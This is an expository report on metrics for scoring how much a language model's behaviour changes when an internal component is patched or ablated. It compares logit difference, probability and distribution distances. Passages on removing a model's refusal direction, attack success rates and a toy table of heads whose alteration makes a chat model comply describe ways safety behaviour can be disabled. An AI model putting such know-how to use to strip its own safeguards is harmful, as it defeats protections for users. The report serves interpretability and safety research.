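# Choosing a metric for how much a model's behaviour changes when an internal component is altered

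## What is altered, what is read and what is compared

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to trace this behaviour to the parts of the network that produce it. In one standard experiment, researchers alter a single component, run the model again, and measure how much its behaviour changes. The resulting number, called the effect score, lets them rank hundreds or thousands of components by importance.

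In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied the metric and other details of the method on several tasks and found that these choices could change which components appeared to matter. Understanding why requires knowing what the components do and what can be measured.

### From a prompt to next-token probabilities

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then takes its input from that vector and adds its output back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel between layers. The vector has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. *Language-Switching Triggers Take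 a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a Llama-type model with 32 layers and a vector of 4,096 entries at each token position.

Attention heads and MLP layers both write to the stream. An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes weights over the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted average of the vectors at those positions, and adds a transformed version of that average to the current position. The heads in a layer run in parallel and each adds its own output, so a researcher can alter one without altering the others in that layer. An MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer) works on each position separately, passing the vector through two matrices with a non-linear function between them. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this literature, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in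 total.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$z = x_n^L W_U, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $x_n^L$ is the residual stream at the last token $n$ after the last layer $L$, $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $p_i$ is its probability. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the prediction comes from the last position, the only one with access to the whole prompt. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. A token whose logit is higher than another's by $d$ is $e^d$ times as probable.

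Since the stream is a sum, the logits are very nearly a sum too, with a direct contribution from each head and each MLP layer. Researchers can read off these direct contributions, but a component also affects the logits by changing the outputs of later components. To measure the total effect, researchers have to intervene on the component and let the rest of the network recompute.

### Ablation and activation patching

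Ablation removes a component's contribution by putting zero, an average or another uninformative value in place of its output. Activation patching puts in the component's own output from a different prompt. Zhang and Nanda describe patching as three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", whose correct continuation is "Paris", and the researcher stores the outputs of the components under study.
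2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", for which the answer is "Rome", and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" once more, but the researcher overwrites one component's output with the value from the clean run.

The effect is the difference between the corrupted and patched runs. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.30 in the patched run, the component scores 0.28. The researcher then repeats the measurement for the next component.

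Nanda's *Attribution Patching* explains why the two prompts are so alike. Any prompt activates many mechanisms at once, such as some that detect English text and others that detect that a name should follow. If two prompts differ in only one detail, the mechanisms they share behave the same way in both runs, and swapping an output between the runs mostly doesn't affect them. What the experiment can find therefore depends on how the second prompt differs from the first. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give an example in which the prompt to be overwritten is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates components that deal with the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates components that deal with the language.

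The drawback of this precision is that a component that does the same work on both prompts scores about zero under patching, however badly the model would do without it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) gives an exact version of this result for a simplified single-block model. In that model, patching a component shifts the quantity that decides the answer by the component's weight times the contrast between the two prompts, while ablating it shifts that quantity by the same weight times the component's value on the receiving prompt alone. Neither shift bounds the other, so a component can look dispensable in one experiment and essential in the other without any error in either.

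The result also depends on which run is altered. Copying a component's clean output into the corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying its corrupted output into the clean run tests whether it is necessary for the answer. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, restoring one recovers the answer, but corrupting one changes nothing. If the model needs both heads, the answer is lost when either is corrupted, and restoring only one doesn't recover it.

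### Four choices behind one score

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the effect of a component $c$ on a prompt $x$ as

$$A_c = \mathrm{diff}\big(f(x),\; f(x \mid \mathrm{do}(f^c(x)=\tilde h))\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output, $f^c(x)$ is the component's normal output, $\tilde h$ is the value that replaces it, and "do" marks an intervention. In the Eiffel Tower example, $x$ is the corrupted prompt and $\tilde h$ comes from the clean one. A working experiment also has to specify which part of the result to read and how to pool many prompts. With these written out, the score becomes

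$$S_c = \operatorname*{agg}_{x,\,t}\; D\big(R(x,t),\; R(x,t \mid c \leftarrow \tilde h)\big)$$

and it has four parts for the researcher to fill in.

The replacement $\tilde h$ specifies how to alter the component. The reading $R$ is what we measure afterwards at token position $t$. It can be the logits of two candidate answers, the whole output distribution, or something inside the network, such as a later head's attention to a name. The comparison $D$ turns the original and altered readings into one number. Subtraction keeps the sign, so it distinguishes a component that helps from one that hurts. A distance is never negative, so it shows that the reading changed but not in which direction.

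The last part, agg, pools the numbers over prompts and positions, and how it does so can determine the result. If a head raises the correct answer's logit by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, its average effect is zero, but its average absolute effect is 2. Pooling can also remove noise. Nanda reports that GPT-2 small has a fixed bias of about 1 logit towards "John" over "Mary" whatever the prompt, and that averaging each prompt with its mirror image cancels this bias.

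Pooling over components raises a similar problem. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) describes patching every attention head and MLP layer in two small models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, to see which affect the model's choice of software tool. Attention accounted for 80–88% of the summed effect. However, there are far more heads than MLP layers, and the average MLP layer had 1.94 times the effect of the average head in Gemma and 4.19 times in Qwen. The same measurements therefore show that attention matters most in total and that an MLP layer matters more than a head on average. A score reported without its four choices is thus hard to interpret. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) gives much the same list of what a patching result depends on: source, target, location, token range and metric.

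### Two recurring examples

The first example is a sentence to complete: "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced this task in *Interpretability in the Wild* as a test bed on GPT-2 small. Over 100,000 prompts, the logit of the correct name was higher than that of the other name in 99.3% of cases and by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The correct name's average probability was only 49%, presumably because much of the rest went to words that are neither name.

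Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small has an accuracy of 79.7% on it, compared with an older figure of 99.3%. The prompts may differ somewhat, but the gap is more likely due to the older figure being based only on which of two names scores higher. The model can score "Mary" above "John" and still score some third word above both.

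A corrupted prompt is easy to make by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the correct answer. The task has one correct token, known in advance, and one obvious incorrect alternative.

Refusal of a harmful request, the other example, has neither. A chat model asked for bomb-making instructions can decline or comply in many different ways. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that the chat models it tested refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but far fewer after the experimenters removed a single direction from the models' internal activations. The paper scores refusal and safety separately because a response that does not refuse may still be harmless.

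The usual summary here is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests whose response a judge counts as harmful compliance. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on language models, defines it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big)$$

where $x_i$ is one of $N$ test prompts, $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's response of $T$ tokens, $y$ is the harmful behaviour that the prompts aim to elicit, and $c$ is a classifier that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. (This $c$ is a judge, not a component.) When the "attack" is the alteration of a component, the effect score is the rise in this rate over the unaltered model.

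An attack's measured success rate depends on the evaluator. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated evaluators the same 1,040 responses, which an automated attack had drawn from Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the evaluator and the model, compared with 4.2% and 5.0% under one human annotator's labels. The older Llama looked more vulnerable under HarmBench's classifier and less vulnerable under OpenAI's moderation tool, though only the latter difference remained significant after statistical correction. The evaluators disagree partly because they apply different criteria. For example, when asked for fake news, one model wrote an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and noted that it was false, which a check for refusal phrases counts as a successful attack.

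Large effects are less vulnerable to this problem. When Wan and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the same two models, all eight evaluators gave a success rate at least 58 points higher than for the other attack.

### Three questions that need different scores

People tend to call a component "important" without distinguishing whether it matters at all, whether it matters for a particular answer, and whether altering it makes the model less safe.

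A head might raise the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally because a name should come next. Ablating it would shift probability from both names to words such as "the" or "him". A comparison of whole output distributions would detect this change, but the logit difference between the two names would stay the same. This insensitivity is useful for studying how the model picks the right name, because it filters out whatever makes the model expect a name at all. It is a serious defect if the aim is to find out whether the model can do without the head.

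Neither score is enough to answer the question about safety. Altering a head might move a lot of probability from "Sorry" to "I" even though the model refuses either way. Or it might move only a little, but enough to make the model comply with a request it had narrowly refused. A damaged model might also stop refusing because it produces gibberish. A person or an automated grader has to read the responses to tell these cases apart, and researchers have to decide beforehand whether to look for a missing refusal, compliance with the request, or text that could do harm.

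### Searching for components and confirming a claim

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory work, which looks for components, from confirmatory work, which tests a claim about components already found. In exploratory work, researchers usually patch components one at a time across the whole model. Most components have modest effects, so the metric should register small changes. A metric that changes only when the model's top answer changes would miss many components that contribute to the behaviour. In confirmatory work, researchers patch many components together and check whether the behaviour remains. The choice of metric matters less here, and sensible metrics should agree.

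Researchers typically try to confirm a circuit, a subset of components and connections thought to carry out a given behaviour. The first test is faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's output when the outputs of everything outside it are replaced. For the indirect-object task, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small. They measured faithfulness as $|F(M)-F(C)|$, where $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ the full model and $C$ the circuit. The gap was 0.46, compared with 3.56 for the full model's average logit difference, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

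Faithfulness is itself an effect score and involves the same four choices. A good value doesn't show that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues tried a simpler circuit as a baseline, and its faithfulness gap was only 0.1 even though it omitted backup heads, which compensate when other heads are ablated. They had found these backup heads by ablating all the "name mover" heads, which copy the correct name to the output. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads compensated. A search that ablates heads one at a time can therefore underestimate the heads that normally produce the behaviour.

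Some recent studies choose components with one score and check them with another. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) selects heads using a fast approximation to patching, then removes increasingly large sets of these heads from clean prompts to test whether behaviour changes. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) scores whole sets of heads during the search, on both removal and recovery. It compares its method with one that first ranks heads individually, but the two differ in both objective and search procedure, so any advantage cannot be attributed to the search procedure alone.

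## Scores built on chosen answer tokens

Many patching experiments measure the model's output for only one or two tokens. In the Eiffel Tower example, these are the correct answer $r$ ("Paris") and the corrupted prompt's answer $r'$ ("Rome"). Researchers can turn the same measurements into a score in several ways.

### From probability to accuracy

The most direct score is the change in the correct answer's probability,

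$$\Delta P = P_{\text{pt}}(r) - P_{*}(r)$$

where pt stands for the patched run and * for the corrupted run. The log-probability change, $\log P_{\text{pt}}(r) - \log P_{*}(r)$, measures proportional changes instead, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as a rise from 0.4 to 0.8.

The logit difference compares the two answers with each other:

$$\mathrm{LD} = z_r - z_{r'} = \log\frac{P(r)}{P(r')}$$

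The two expressions are equal because softmax divides both answers by the same total, which cancels. Zhang and Nanda normalise the change in logit difference by the gap between the clean run (cl) and the corrupted run:

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{pt}} - \mathrm{LD}_{*}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{cl}} - \mathrm{LD}_{*}}$$

A patch that changes nothing scores 0, and a patch that fully restores the clean preference scores 1. Suppose the clean run favours "Paris" by 4 logits, the corrupted run favours "Rome" by 4, and the patched run favours "Rome" by 2. The patch has recovered 2 of the 8 logits between the corrupted and clean runs, so it scores 0.25. Patching a head that pushes towards "Rome" gives a score below 0.

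Some researchers use only the correct answer's logit. Heimersheim and Nanda find that this tends to work in practice but call it somewhat unprincipled, because a component that adds 1 to every logit would raise the score without changing the output probabilities.

Rank is the correct answer's place when all tokens are sorted by logit. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct answer ranks first. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) uses "logit flip" for the share of prompts on which the intervention reverses the sign of the logit difference. These scores are easy to understand, but they miss any change that doesn't cross a threshold. Suppose the corrupted run favours the wrong answer by 3.5 logits, and patching each of four heads shifts the difference by 1 logit towards the correct answer. Patching any one head alone doesn't flip the answer, but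 if the other three are already patched, patching the fourth does, and the score attributes the whole effect to that head.

Heimersheim and Nanda therefore consider discrete scores better suited to confirming a circuit than to finding one. Sometimes, though, a discrete score is the only option. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) uses the logit difference to measure how well open-weight models perform, but for proprietary models it can only check whether the correct option appears in the first five tokens of the response.

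### How probability distorts an effect

When only two answers have any real probability, the correct one's probability is $1/(1+e^{-\mathrm{LD}})$. This curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, so adding 1 to the correct answer's logit has very different effects depending on where the model starts:

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | Change in logit difference |
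|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 0.990 | 0.996 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 1 |

Measured by the change in probability, the same contribution looks about 14 times larger when the starting probability is 0.50 than when it is 0.010. Log-probability corrects this at low probabilities but not at high ones, where it barely changes however much more confident the model becomes.

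Probability also exaggerates the gap between strong and weak components when the starting probability is low. If the probability starts at 0.010, a component that adds 4 logits raises it by 0.35, about 21 times as much as a component that adds 1 logit. A plot of probability changes can then suggest that a behaviour depends on one place in the network, even when the logits show one large contribution and several moderate ones.

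Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, using the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, a modest rise in logit difference appears as a jump in probability. After that, both probability and log-probability level off. The correct answer's rank changes only around layer 15, where it moves into second and then first place.

Dividing the probability change by the starting probability doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and Nanda tried a metric of this kind, taken from earlier work on arithmetic, on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, and it produced an extremely sharp peak across the MLP layers. They traced the peak to the tiny probability that the corrupted run gave the correct answer. Dividing by it magnified every difference between layers.

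### Zhang and Nanda's comparison

Zhang and Nanda repeated published experiments under different metrics to find out whether these distortions change conclusions. For the indirect-object task, they used GPT-2 small and averaged over 500 prompts. They corrupted the second "John", then patched the clean output of one attention head at a time into the corrupted run. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean across all heads. They compared probability, normalised logit difference and KL divergence, which here measures how far the whole output distribution is from the clean run's.

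The table lists the detected heads as layer and head number, counting from zero. It includes two variations on the main experiment, one adding random noise to the second "John" and one replacing the first "John" and "Mary" with unrelated names.

| What the corruption changes | Metric | Heads that help the answer | Heads that hurt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
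| | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise on second "John" | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| First "John" and "Mary" become random names | Probability | 9.9 | none |
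| | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| | KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |

In the main experiment, all three metrics find the same five helpful heads and differ only on head 11.10. Heads 11.10 and 10.7 are "negative name movers", which lower the logit of the name they attend to. All three metrics also miss two of the three main name movers, 9.6 and 10.0, which they detect only when the corruption changes the names.

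Probability misses head 11.10 because of a floor effect. In the corrupted run, the model gives the original answer an average probability of only 0.03, and no patch can lower it by more than that because a probability can't fall below zero. The mean effect over all heads was 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, so a harmful head had to score below −0.027 to count as detected. That meant removing about nine-tenths of the remaining probability. Head 11.10 scored −0.022.

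A slightly looser cutoff would have detected it, so this result alone is weak evidence against probability. But if the explanation is right, probability should do better when the corrupted run leaves it more room to fall, and worse when it leaves less. The results fit this. With noise, the average probability of the correct name is 0.13, and probability detects both negative heads. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names in the prompt with unrelated ones, the average fell to 0.0005 and probability detected neither head, while logit difference still could.

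KL divergence misses both negative heads in the last part of the table. The floor effect can't explain this, because a harmful patch can keep increasing the distance from the clean distribution. Of the three metrics, only logit difference detected both heads in every version of the experiment.

The second main test was factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model from the same family. An influential earlier study had concluded that the model retrieves a fact while processing the last token of the subject, such as the end of "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of factual prompts with matching lengths and different answers. They patched five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at every token position, and summed the effects over layers. The total at the last subject token was 4.33 times the total at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, and 1.22 times when measured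 by logit difference. When they corrupted the subject with noise instead of replacing it with a different subject, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so which position had the larger total depended on the metric. In GPT-J, probability also tended to put more weight on the last subject token.

Much of this probably happens because probability tends to enlarge the gap between strong and weak effects. There is a real effect at the last subject token, but a researcher who saw only the probability plot would think effects were far more concentrated there than the logits suggest.

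When Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts by replacing tokens, probability again detected fewer heads than logit difference on two smaller tasks. The first task was to complete the documentation of a Python function, using a four-layer model and 200 prompts. At the last position, probability found heads 3.0 and 3.6, KL divergence added 2.3, and logit difference also added 3.5. The second task was to complete a date range with a later year, using GPT-2 small and 300 prompts. Probability found 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1, and logit difference added 6.9 and 10.4. Earlier circuit work had also found 6.9, but Zhang and Nanda don't list 10.4 among the heads it confirmed, so a longer list of heads isn't necessarily more accurate.

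### The case for logit difference

Logit difference suits a transformer because the logits are very nearly the sum of the components' contributions. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that subtracts 1 from the logit of any repeated name. It adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of "Mary" whatever the other components do, but its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on all of them.

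The score can be negative and has no lower bound, so it can show the full effect of heads that hurt performance. It doesn't change when a head raises the logits of both names equally. Zhang and Nanda argue that such a head doesn't belong in a circuit for choosing between the names, but probability and log-probability would both count it as contributing.

These arguments don't apply to every component, since a head whose output depends on the outputs of earlier heads won't contribute a fixed number of logits. Nanda co-wrote both papers that recommend logit difference, so their agreement isn't independent. In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) adopted logit difference because of Zhang and Nanda's results, but cautioned that "No choice of *m* is perfect", where *m* is the metric.

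*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reached a different conclusion for automated searches, in which an algorithm tests connections by removing them one at a time and keeps those that matter. KL divergence was the "least flawed" metric tried. In an early version of the search that maximised logit difference on the indirect-object task, the circuit's score ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 during a single run, against a reference value of 3.55. Once the score exceeds the full model's, a search designed to match that model's score starts discarding components it would otherwise keep, and the result depends on the order in which it visits them.

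Such overshooting is easy because a circuit that leaves out the negative heads can match or exceed the full model's logit difference with only half of the helpful heads. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two scores. Both use a logit difference normalised so that 0 corresponds to a model with every component ablated and 1 to the full model. The circuit performance ratio is the area under this value across circuit sizes, so any gain raises it. The circuit-model distance is the area between the value and 1, so overshooting increases it as much as falling short does. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that used the same two scores.

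### What logit difference misses

The researcher has to choose the two tokens, which is easy for "Mary" and "John" but not for tasks with many acceptable answers. For sentiment, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* averages the difference over a set of positive words and a set of negative ones. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studies acronym completion and subtracts the highest logit among all the other capital letters from the correct letter's logit. The incorrect letter then doesn't have to be chosen in advance, but it can differ between the corrupted and patched runs, so a change in the score may involve two different pairs of tokens.

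Some prompt pairs don't allow a two-token score. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), which studies subject-verb agreement, uses one only when the clean and corrupted prompts call for different verb endings. When both call for the same ending, there is no contrast to restore, which leaves only the target's own logit.

*Alignment is Localized* (2025) extends the idea to whole responses by taking $\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$, where $y^+$ is a response people preferred and $y^-$ is one they rejected. This has to be a difference of log-probabilities rather than logits because, after the first token on which the responses differ, the model is predicting from different texts and the softmax totals no longer cancel.

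The opposite problem is that the score ignores all tokens except the chosen answers. If a patch damages the model so badly that all tokens become equally likely, the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 0. In the earlier example, where the two runs had differences of 4 and −4, this patch would score 0.5, as if it had restored half of the model's knowledge. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this false positive, which arises because the corrupted run starts with a high probability on the wrong answer. They suggest checking the two answers' logits or log-probabilities separately.

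In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) guard against the same problem in studying how models follow rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise cat". They count a flipped answer only if the two answers have a combined probability of at least 0.30. As a check, they patched in random vectors of the same size as the real ones. With this condition, these flipped the answer on only about 2% of prompts. They also report a normalised logit difference, but describe the condition only for flips.

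Normalisation can produce misleading scores. If the clean and corrupted runs hardly differ on a prompt, the denominator is close to zero and a trivial change gives an enormous score. If the clean run favours the correct answer less than the corrupted run does, the denominator is negative, so a patch that helps the correct answer gets a negative score. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies a non-transformer model, replaces a denominator of exactly zero with 1 and takes the absolute value of all other denominators. A helpful patch then scores positively on every prompt, but where the original denominator was negative, returning fully to the clean run scores −1 instead of 1. Very small denominators also still inflate scores.

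Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, avoid most of these problems by dividing the mean effect by the mean gap. Another option is to choose prompts on which the two runs clearly disagree. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) does this when it measures a model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence with a full stop. This makes the scores less noisy, but they describe only the selected prompts.

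Tanyel and Ayvaz also examine scores above 100%. In one published case, copying a single learned direction scored 109.8%, while copying the whole internal state that contained it scored exactly 100%. They prove that when a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, as long as the changes are small enough for a linear approximation. A part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together move the answer in the opposite direction.

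Training a direction to produce the largest possible effect favours such parts. Across fourteen models, the researchers changed only the training objective, so that the direction was trained to match the effect of replacing the whole input. At the last state before the output, the scores fell from far above that effect to close to it. A score above 1 is therefore no stronger evidence than a score of 1 that a researcher has found the right part. Accuracy can hide the excess, because a larger effect doesn't change an answer that has already flipped.

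### Reading several scores together

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing many metrics for every patching experiment, because running the model takes most of the compute and each additional metric adds almost none. They suggest keeping one table with a row for each experiment and a column for each metric. Agreement between metrics strengthens a result. When metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most.

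Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, give more specific reasons for combining logits with probabilities. They studied how models choose the letter of an answer to a multiple-choice question. Logits reveal when a component pushes an option down, an effect that probabilities can hide because a rejected option's probability is already near zero. Probabilities show how the options compare with every other token, which indicates whether the model would produce one of them. They also allow comparisons between models whose logits have different scales, and they distinguish a change specific to the answer letters from a shift across the whole vocabulary.

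A finding by Wiegreffe and colleagues shows why the other tokens matter. They labelled the options Q, Z, R and X instead of A, B, C and D, and converted the internal state at each layer into token scores. Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B sometimes gave high scores to A, B, C and D in the middle layers and switched to Q, Z, R and X only in late ones. The difference between the logits of Q and Z would have missed this because it doesn't include the scores for A, B, C and D.

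Other papers also report more than one metric. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) restores the attention patterns of individual heads and reports the change in both the correct option's probability and its logit. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) reports a recovery ratio along with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares whole output distributions.

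### Larger and newer models

Zhang and Nanda tested only models of up to 6 billion parameters and patched only from the clean run into the corrupted one. Later work applies similar scores to newer and larger models. The MIB benchmark includes models of up to 8 billion parameters, and Thavarasa and Sukumar use Gemma-3-12B. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies models that process images as well as text, and scores 1,152 heads by the change in the gap between two answer letters. It then patches the highest-scoring heads together, tests them on prompt pairs not used to select them, and compares them with random sets of the same size.

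Some work still uses probability. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* selects heads in Llama-3.1-70B by how much restoring them is estimated to raise the probability of the correct answer. Its check at that size compared a fast approximation with full patching and found that the two agreed closely on the strongest heads but less well on the complete ranking. Because both used the same kind of score, the check doesn't show whether logit difference would have selected different heads in a model of that size.

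## Scores that compare whole output distributions

A score based on two answer tokens ignores the rest of the vocabulary. Comparing all the next-token probabilities avoids this, and no tokens have to be chosen in advance. Let $P$ be the original model's output distribution and $Q$ the distribution after a component is altered, with $p_i$ and $q_i$ their probabilities for token $i$. The score measures how far apart $P$ and $Q$ are in a single number. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* reviews ten such measures and the bounds that connect them. Four of them (KL divergence, total variation, Hellinger distance and Wasserstein distance) are relevant here, as is Jensen-Shannon divergence.

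### Five measures of distance

KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, with each token weighted by its probability in the first distribution:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. KL is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. Swapping the distributions gives $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,P) = \sum_i q_i \ln(q_i/p_i)$, which is usually a different number. In this report, "forward KL" is weighted by the original model's probabilities and "reverse KL" is weighted by the altered model's.

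The direction of the KL divergence determines which tokens dominate the score. Forward KL is most sensitive to tokens that become very unlikely after the alteration. If a token originally had a probability of 0.04, every tenfold drop in its new probability adds about 0.09 nats, and a new probability of exactly zero makes the divergence infinite. Reverse KL is most sensitive to tokens that were very unlikely before the alteration. For example, if altering a head raises "Sure" from one in a million to 0.40 and shrinks all other tokens in proportion, forward KL is 0.51 nats and reverse KL is 4.9 nats. If "Sure" had started at one in a billion, forward KL would be about the same, but reverse KL would be higher.

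Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,M)$$

Swapping $P$ and $Q$ doesn't change the divergence. Each token's probability in $M$ is at least half its probability in $P$ or $Q$, so neither $P/M$ nor $Q/M$ can exceed 2. The divergence therefore can't exceed $\ln 2$, which is about 0.693 nats or exactly 1 bit. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) proves that it reaches this maximum only when the two distributions have no token in common. Its square root also satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between two distributions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third.

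Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_i \lvert p_i - q_i \rvert$$

The total variation is the share of probability that has to move to turn $P$ into $Q$. It is also the largest change in the probability of any set of tokens. For example, the total probability of the tokens that begin a refusal can't change by more than the total variation.

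Hellinger distance uses square roots of the probabilities:

$$H(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12 \sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2} = \sqrt{1 - \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}}$$

The square roots give more weight to changes in low-probability tokens. A rise in probability from 0 to 0.01 adds about 200 times as much to $H^2$ as a rise from 0.50 to 0.51, whereas total variation weights the two rises equally.

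Wasserstein distance also takes account of where the probability moves. The researcher first assigns a distance $d(i,j)$ to every pair of tokens and then finds the cheapest way to turn $P$ into $Q$:

$$W(P,Q) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\, d(i,j)$$

Here $\pi_{ij}$ is the probability moved from token $i$ to token $j$. If all different tokens are at distance 1 from each other, Wasserstein distance equals total variation. *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) defines both as the largest difference between the averages of a test function under the two distributions. The test function for total variation returns 1 for some outcomes and 0 for the rest, while for Wasserstein distance its values at two points can't differ by more than the distance between them.

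The next table summarises these properties. Its last column shows how much a token adds to the score when its original probability is $p$ and its new probability approaches zero.

| Measure | Range | Symmetric | Contribution of a vanishing token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0 to infinity | No | Grows without limit |
| Reverse KL | 0 to infinity | No | Shrinks to zero |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0 to 0.693 nats | Yes | Levels off at about 0.35$p$ |
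| Total variation | 0 to 1 | Yes | Levels off at 0.5$p$ |
| Hellinger | 0 to 1 | Yes | Levels off at 0.5$p$ (in $H^2$) |
| Wasserstein | 0 to the largest token distance | Yes | At most $p$ times the largest distance |

In theory, softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so forward KL is finite. In practice, tiny probabilities can dominate it and turn rounding error into a noticeable score.

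### Three heads and one refusal

Suppose a chat model receives a harmful request and can open its reply with "I", "Sorry", "Sure" or some other token. In this example, "I" and "Sorry" always begin refusals, and the other openings never do. A researcher alters three heads, one at a time, and records the probabilities:

| | I | Sorry | Sure | Other | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
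| Original | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Head A altered | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Head B altered | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Head C altered | 0.842 | 0.1479 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Altering head A changes how the model words its refusal. Altering head B makes the model much more likely to comply, and altering head C makes it slightly less likely to. The scores are:

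| Score | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (nats) | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 1.09 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Jensen-Shannon (nats) | 0.244 | 0.107 | 0.014 |
| Total variation | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.042 |
| Hellinger | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Change in refusal probability | 0 | −0.36 | +0.04 |

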